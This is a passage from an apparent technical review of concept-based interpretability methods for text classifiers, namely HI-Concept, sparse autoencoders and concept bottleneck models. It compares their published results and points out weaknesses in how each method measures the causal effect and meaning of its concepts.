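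HI-Concept describes each internal vector by its similarity to a small number of learned directions, called concepts. A small network reconstructs the vector from these similarity scores, and the rest of the classifier turns the reconstruction into a prediction. Earlier methods such as ConceptSHAP mainly reward concepts that can be used to recover the original predictions. A concept that duplicates information from the others can meet this criterion even if removing it does not change the predictions.

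HI-Concept adds a term to the training objective that rewards large changes:

$$L_{\text{causal}}=-\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{x}\bigl|\hat f(x)-\hat f(x\setminus i)\bigr|.$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the output from the reconstructed vector, $\hat f(x\setminus i)$ is the output after setting concept $i$ to zero, and $S$ is a selection of concepts. Training minimises the objective, so the minus sign pushes it towards concepts whose removal has a large effect. Another term keeps the reconstructed vectors close to the originals.

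The accuracy-change test removes one concept at a time and measures how much this changes the share of the classifier's original predictions that the concepts can recover. Each method had ten concepts.

| Classifier and dataset | Recovered, ConceptSHAP | Average change, ConceptSHAP | Recovered, HI-Concept | Average change, HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 95.8% | 0.1 points | 93.0% | 9.0 points |
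| BERT, news | 93.5% | 4.4 points | 99.9% | 10.5 points |
| Llama, film reviews | 18.8% | 1.6 points | 87.9% | 28.7 points |
| Llama, news | 17.0% | 2.8 points | 81.5% | 27.8 points |

The gains on Llama, a large language model with 7 billion parameters, are the hardest to interpret, although they look the most impressive. ConceptSHAP recovered fewer than one in five of Llama's predictions before any concept was removed, so removing one could do little further damage. A better comparison is HI-Concept with and without the causal term. For BERT on news, both versions recovered 99.9% of the predictions, but the average change was 10.5 points with the term and 2.95 without it.

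In the insertion test, Zhao and colleagues started with only the most important concept and added the rest one by one. They expected recovery to improve gradually if each concept mattered, and they report that only HI-Concept showed this for every classifier. Their plotted values for T5, another language model, don't show a gradual improvement. On news, HI-Concept recovered none of T5's predictions with one to five concepts, 50% with six and 99% with seven. PCA, which T-EBAnO uses to shorten word vectors, recovered 97% with a single component. This may mean that one component contains most of the relevant information, not that the component has no causal effect.

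In a user study, people tried to predict BERT's label for 100 news items. They were right 72.5% of the time without help, 80.5% with HI-Concept's highlights and keywords, and 68.5% with ConceptSHAP's. This suggests HI-Concept's concepts help people predict the model's labels, although the participants had already seen the same items without help.

Neither the training term nor the removal test shows which class a concept supports, because both use absolute changes. The removal takes place inside the reconstruction, so unlike CEBaB's edits, it doesn't show what would happen if someone wrote a different text. HI-Concept's concepts have no names at first, so Zhao and colleagues trace each one to the words that activate it, and a person interprets the list. The strongest news concept had keywords such as "bush", "eu" and "china", which they took to mean political news.

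### Sparse autoencoders

Newer work often uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split an internal vector into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For an internal vector $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}(W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat h=W_2z+b_2.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$. Because only a few features are active for each input, researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable idea.

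Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a BERT classifier that sorts news into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The autoencoder expands the 768 numbers representing each word into 6,144 features, with eight active per word. Since there are too many features to inspect one by one, their tool, SAEfarer, ranks them by the share of texts that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, among those in which the feature is active. It can also rank features by a specific error, such as labelling Sci/Tech articles as Business.

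These shares measure correlation, as Kerrigan and colleagues point out. A feature for sports scores may be active almost only in articles that the classifier labels Sports, even if switching it off would change nothing. Rare features can also easily rank at the top, because a feature active in only one text has a share of either 0% or 100%.

SAEfarer's users name each feature themselves, after reading the passages that activate it most strongly and trying out their own sentences. The resulting name can be too narrow. One feature's strongest activations concerned nuclear weapons, but its weaker ones covered international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and weakly to "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. The ranking counts weak and strong activations equally, so a feature's share for World or Sci/Tech may depend largely on texts that don't fit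 its name. In a pilot study with five doctoral students, some also couldn't reproduce a feature's behaviour with test sentences, partly because words outside the displayed passage affect the activation.

ClassifSAE also switches features off. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) train the autoencoder on one vector per text instead of one per word. At the same time, they train a small classifier to reproduce the language model's labels from a subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant information in that subset. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of texts.

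Le Bail and colleagues then set one feature to zero and record how often the predicted label changes. The rate depends on which texts they include. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of texts and switching it off changes the label in 40% of those, or 2% of all texts. The first rate, 40%, measures how much the feature matters where it occurs, and the second, 2%, measures how much it matters to the classifier's output as a whole. They define both rates but compare methods by the first to avoid penalising rare features.

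Interpretability is measured by how similar the sentences that activate a feature are to one another, calculated with a separate language model. A higher score means the sentences are more closely related. The table gives averages over four datasets, with 20 concepts per method.

| Method | Labels changed, BERT | Similarity, BERT | Labels changed, Llama 8B | Similarity, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
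| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |

HI-Concept changed the most labels for all of the seven language models in the study except Llama 8B. This is unsurprising because its training rewards such changes. ClassifSAE had the highest similarity for every model except Llama 8B, where ConceptSHAP was slightly ahead. However, similarity is an imperfect guide to meaning. "The food was good" and "The food was not good" are similar sentences with opposite meanings. A feature for sarcasm would score poorly because it would be active in texts on unrelated subjects.

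ClassifSAE doesn't directly measure a feature's effect on each class. Le Bail and colleagues assign each feature to the class in which its average activation is highest, which is a correlation. They measure a feature's effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities when the feature is switched off. If this moves 0.40 of probability from Business to Sci/Tech, the result is 0.40, the same as if the probability had moved the other way. Recording the signed change for each class would show the direction without extra runs. A fall of 0.40 in Business would show that the feature supports Business in that text, whatever its average activation.

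### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has the link between concepts and classes built in. It first estimates which named concepts a text contains, then calculates a score for each class from those estimates alone:

$$s_y=b_y+\sum_k w_{yk}\,c_k.$$

Here $c_k$ is the activation of concept $k$ and $w_{yk}$ is its weight for class $y$. Raising $c_k$ by 1 changes the log-odds of Business against Sports by the difference between its weights for the two classes. An auditor can therefore read the direction and size of a concept's effect on every class from the model.

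Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an existing classifier into such a model with a method called CT-CBM. It finds and names the concepts automatically:

1. A language model with 9 billion parameters lists the topics in each text.
2. A clustering program groups similar topics. "Demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", for example, both belong to "supernatural entities".
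3. The language model names each group after reading the 15 topics closest to its centre.
4. CT-CBM scores each concept by its importance to the original classifier and by how reliably the classifier's internal vectors reveal its presence. The importance score builds on Integrated Gradients, the method that NLPGuard uses for its local scores.
5. It adds concepts until the bottleneck model performs within 5% of a version with a direct, unexplained connection from the internal vectors to the label. It then discards that connection.

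For BERT on news, CT-CBM needed 12 concepts, while two earlier bottleneck methods used 41. Its accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.0% for the original classifier. Accuracy fell more on medical abstracts, from 62.7% to 56.7%.

The weights are only as informative as the concept names. Bhan and colleagues used F1 to measure how well the model detects its concepts. They compared CT-CBM's own labels with those from an earlier method, C3M, which takes more computation because it asks a language model about every concept in every text.

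| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Accuracy of final label | F1 for detecting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | C3M | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| News | CT-CBM | 91.1% | 52.1% |
| Film genres | C3M | 92.7% | 84.5% |
| Film genres | CT-CBM | 92.6% | 50.4% |

Final accuracy barely changed when concept detection became much worse. The concept activations may therefore contain information about the class that has little to do with their names, a known problem called leakage. A large weight between "financial terms" and Business would then describe the calculation correctly but give a misleading explanation of the text.

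A concept's name can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, changing "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in a news item switched the label from Business to Sci/Tech. The active concept changed from financial terms to "Security and identification methods", a name that describes neither NVIDIA nor AI.

Correcting concept activations by hand gives more direct evidence that the predictions depend on them. When Bhan and colleagues corrected up to four activations per text, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.8% on news and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres. However, this doesn't measure how much each concept contributes to each class. It also tests the bottleneck model, a new classifier that may reach the same label as the original for different reasons.

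Rewritten texts like those in CEBaB could test both a concept's name and its effect. If a feature stands for complaints about service, changing the waiter from rude to friendly should switch it off, while changing only the food should leave it active. If the name is right but changing the waiter shifts the class probabilities much more than switching off the feature directly, the classifier must also be using information about service that the feature doesn't contain.
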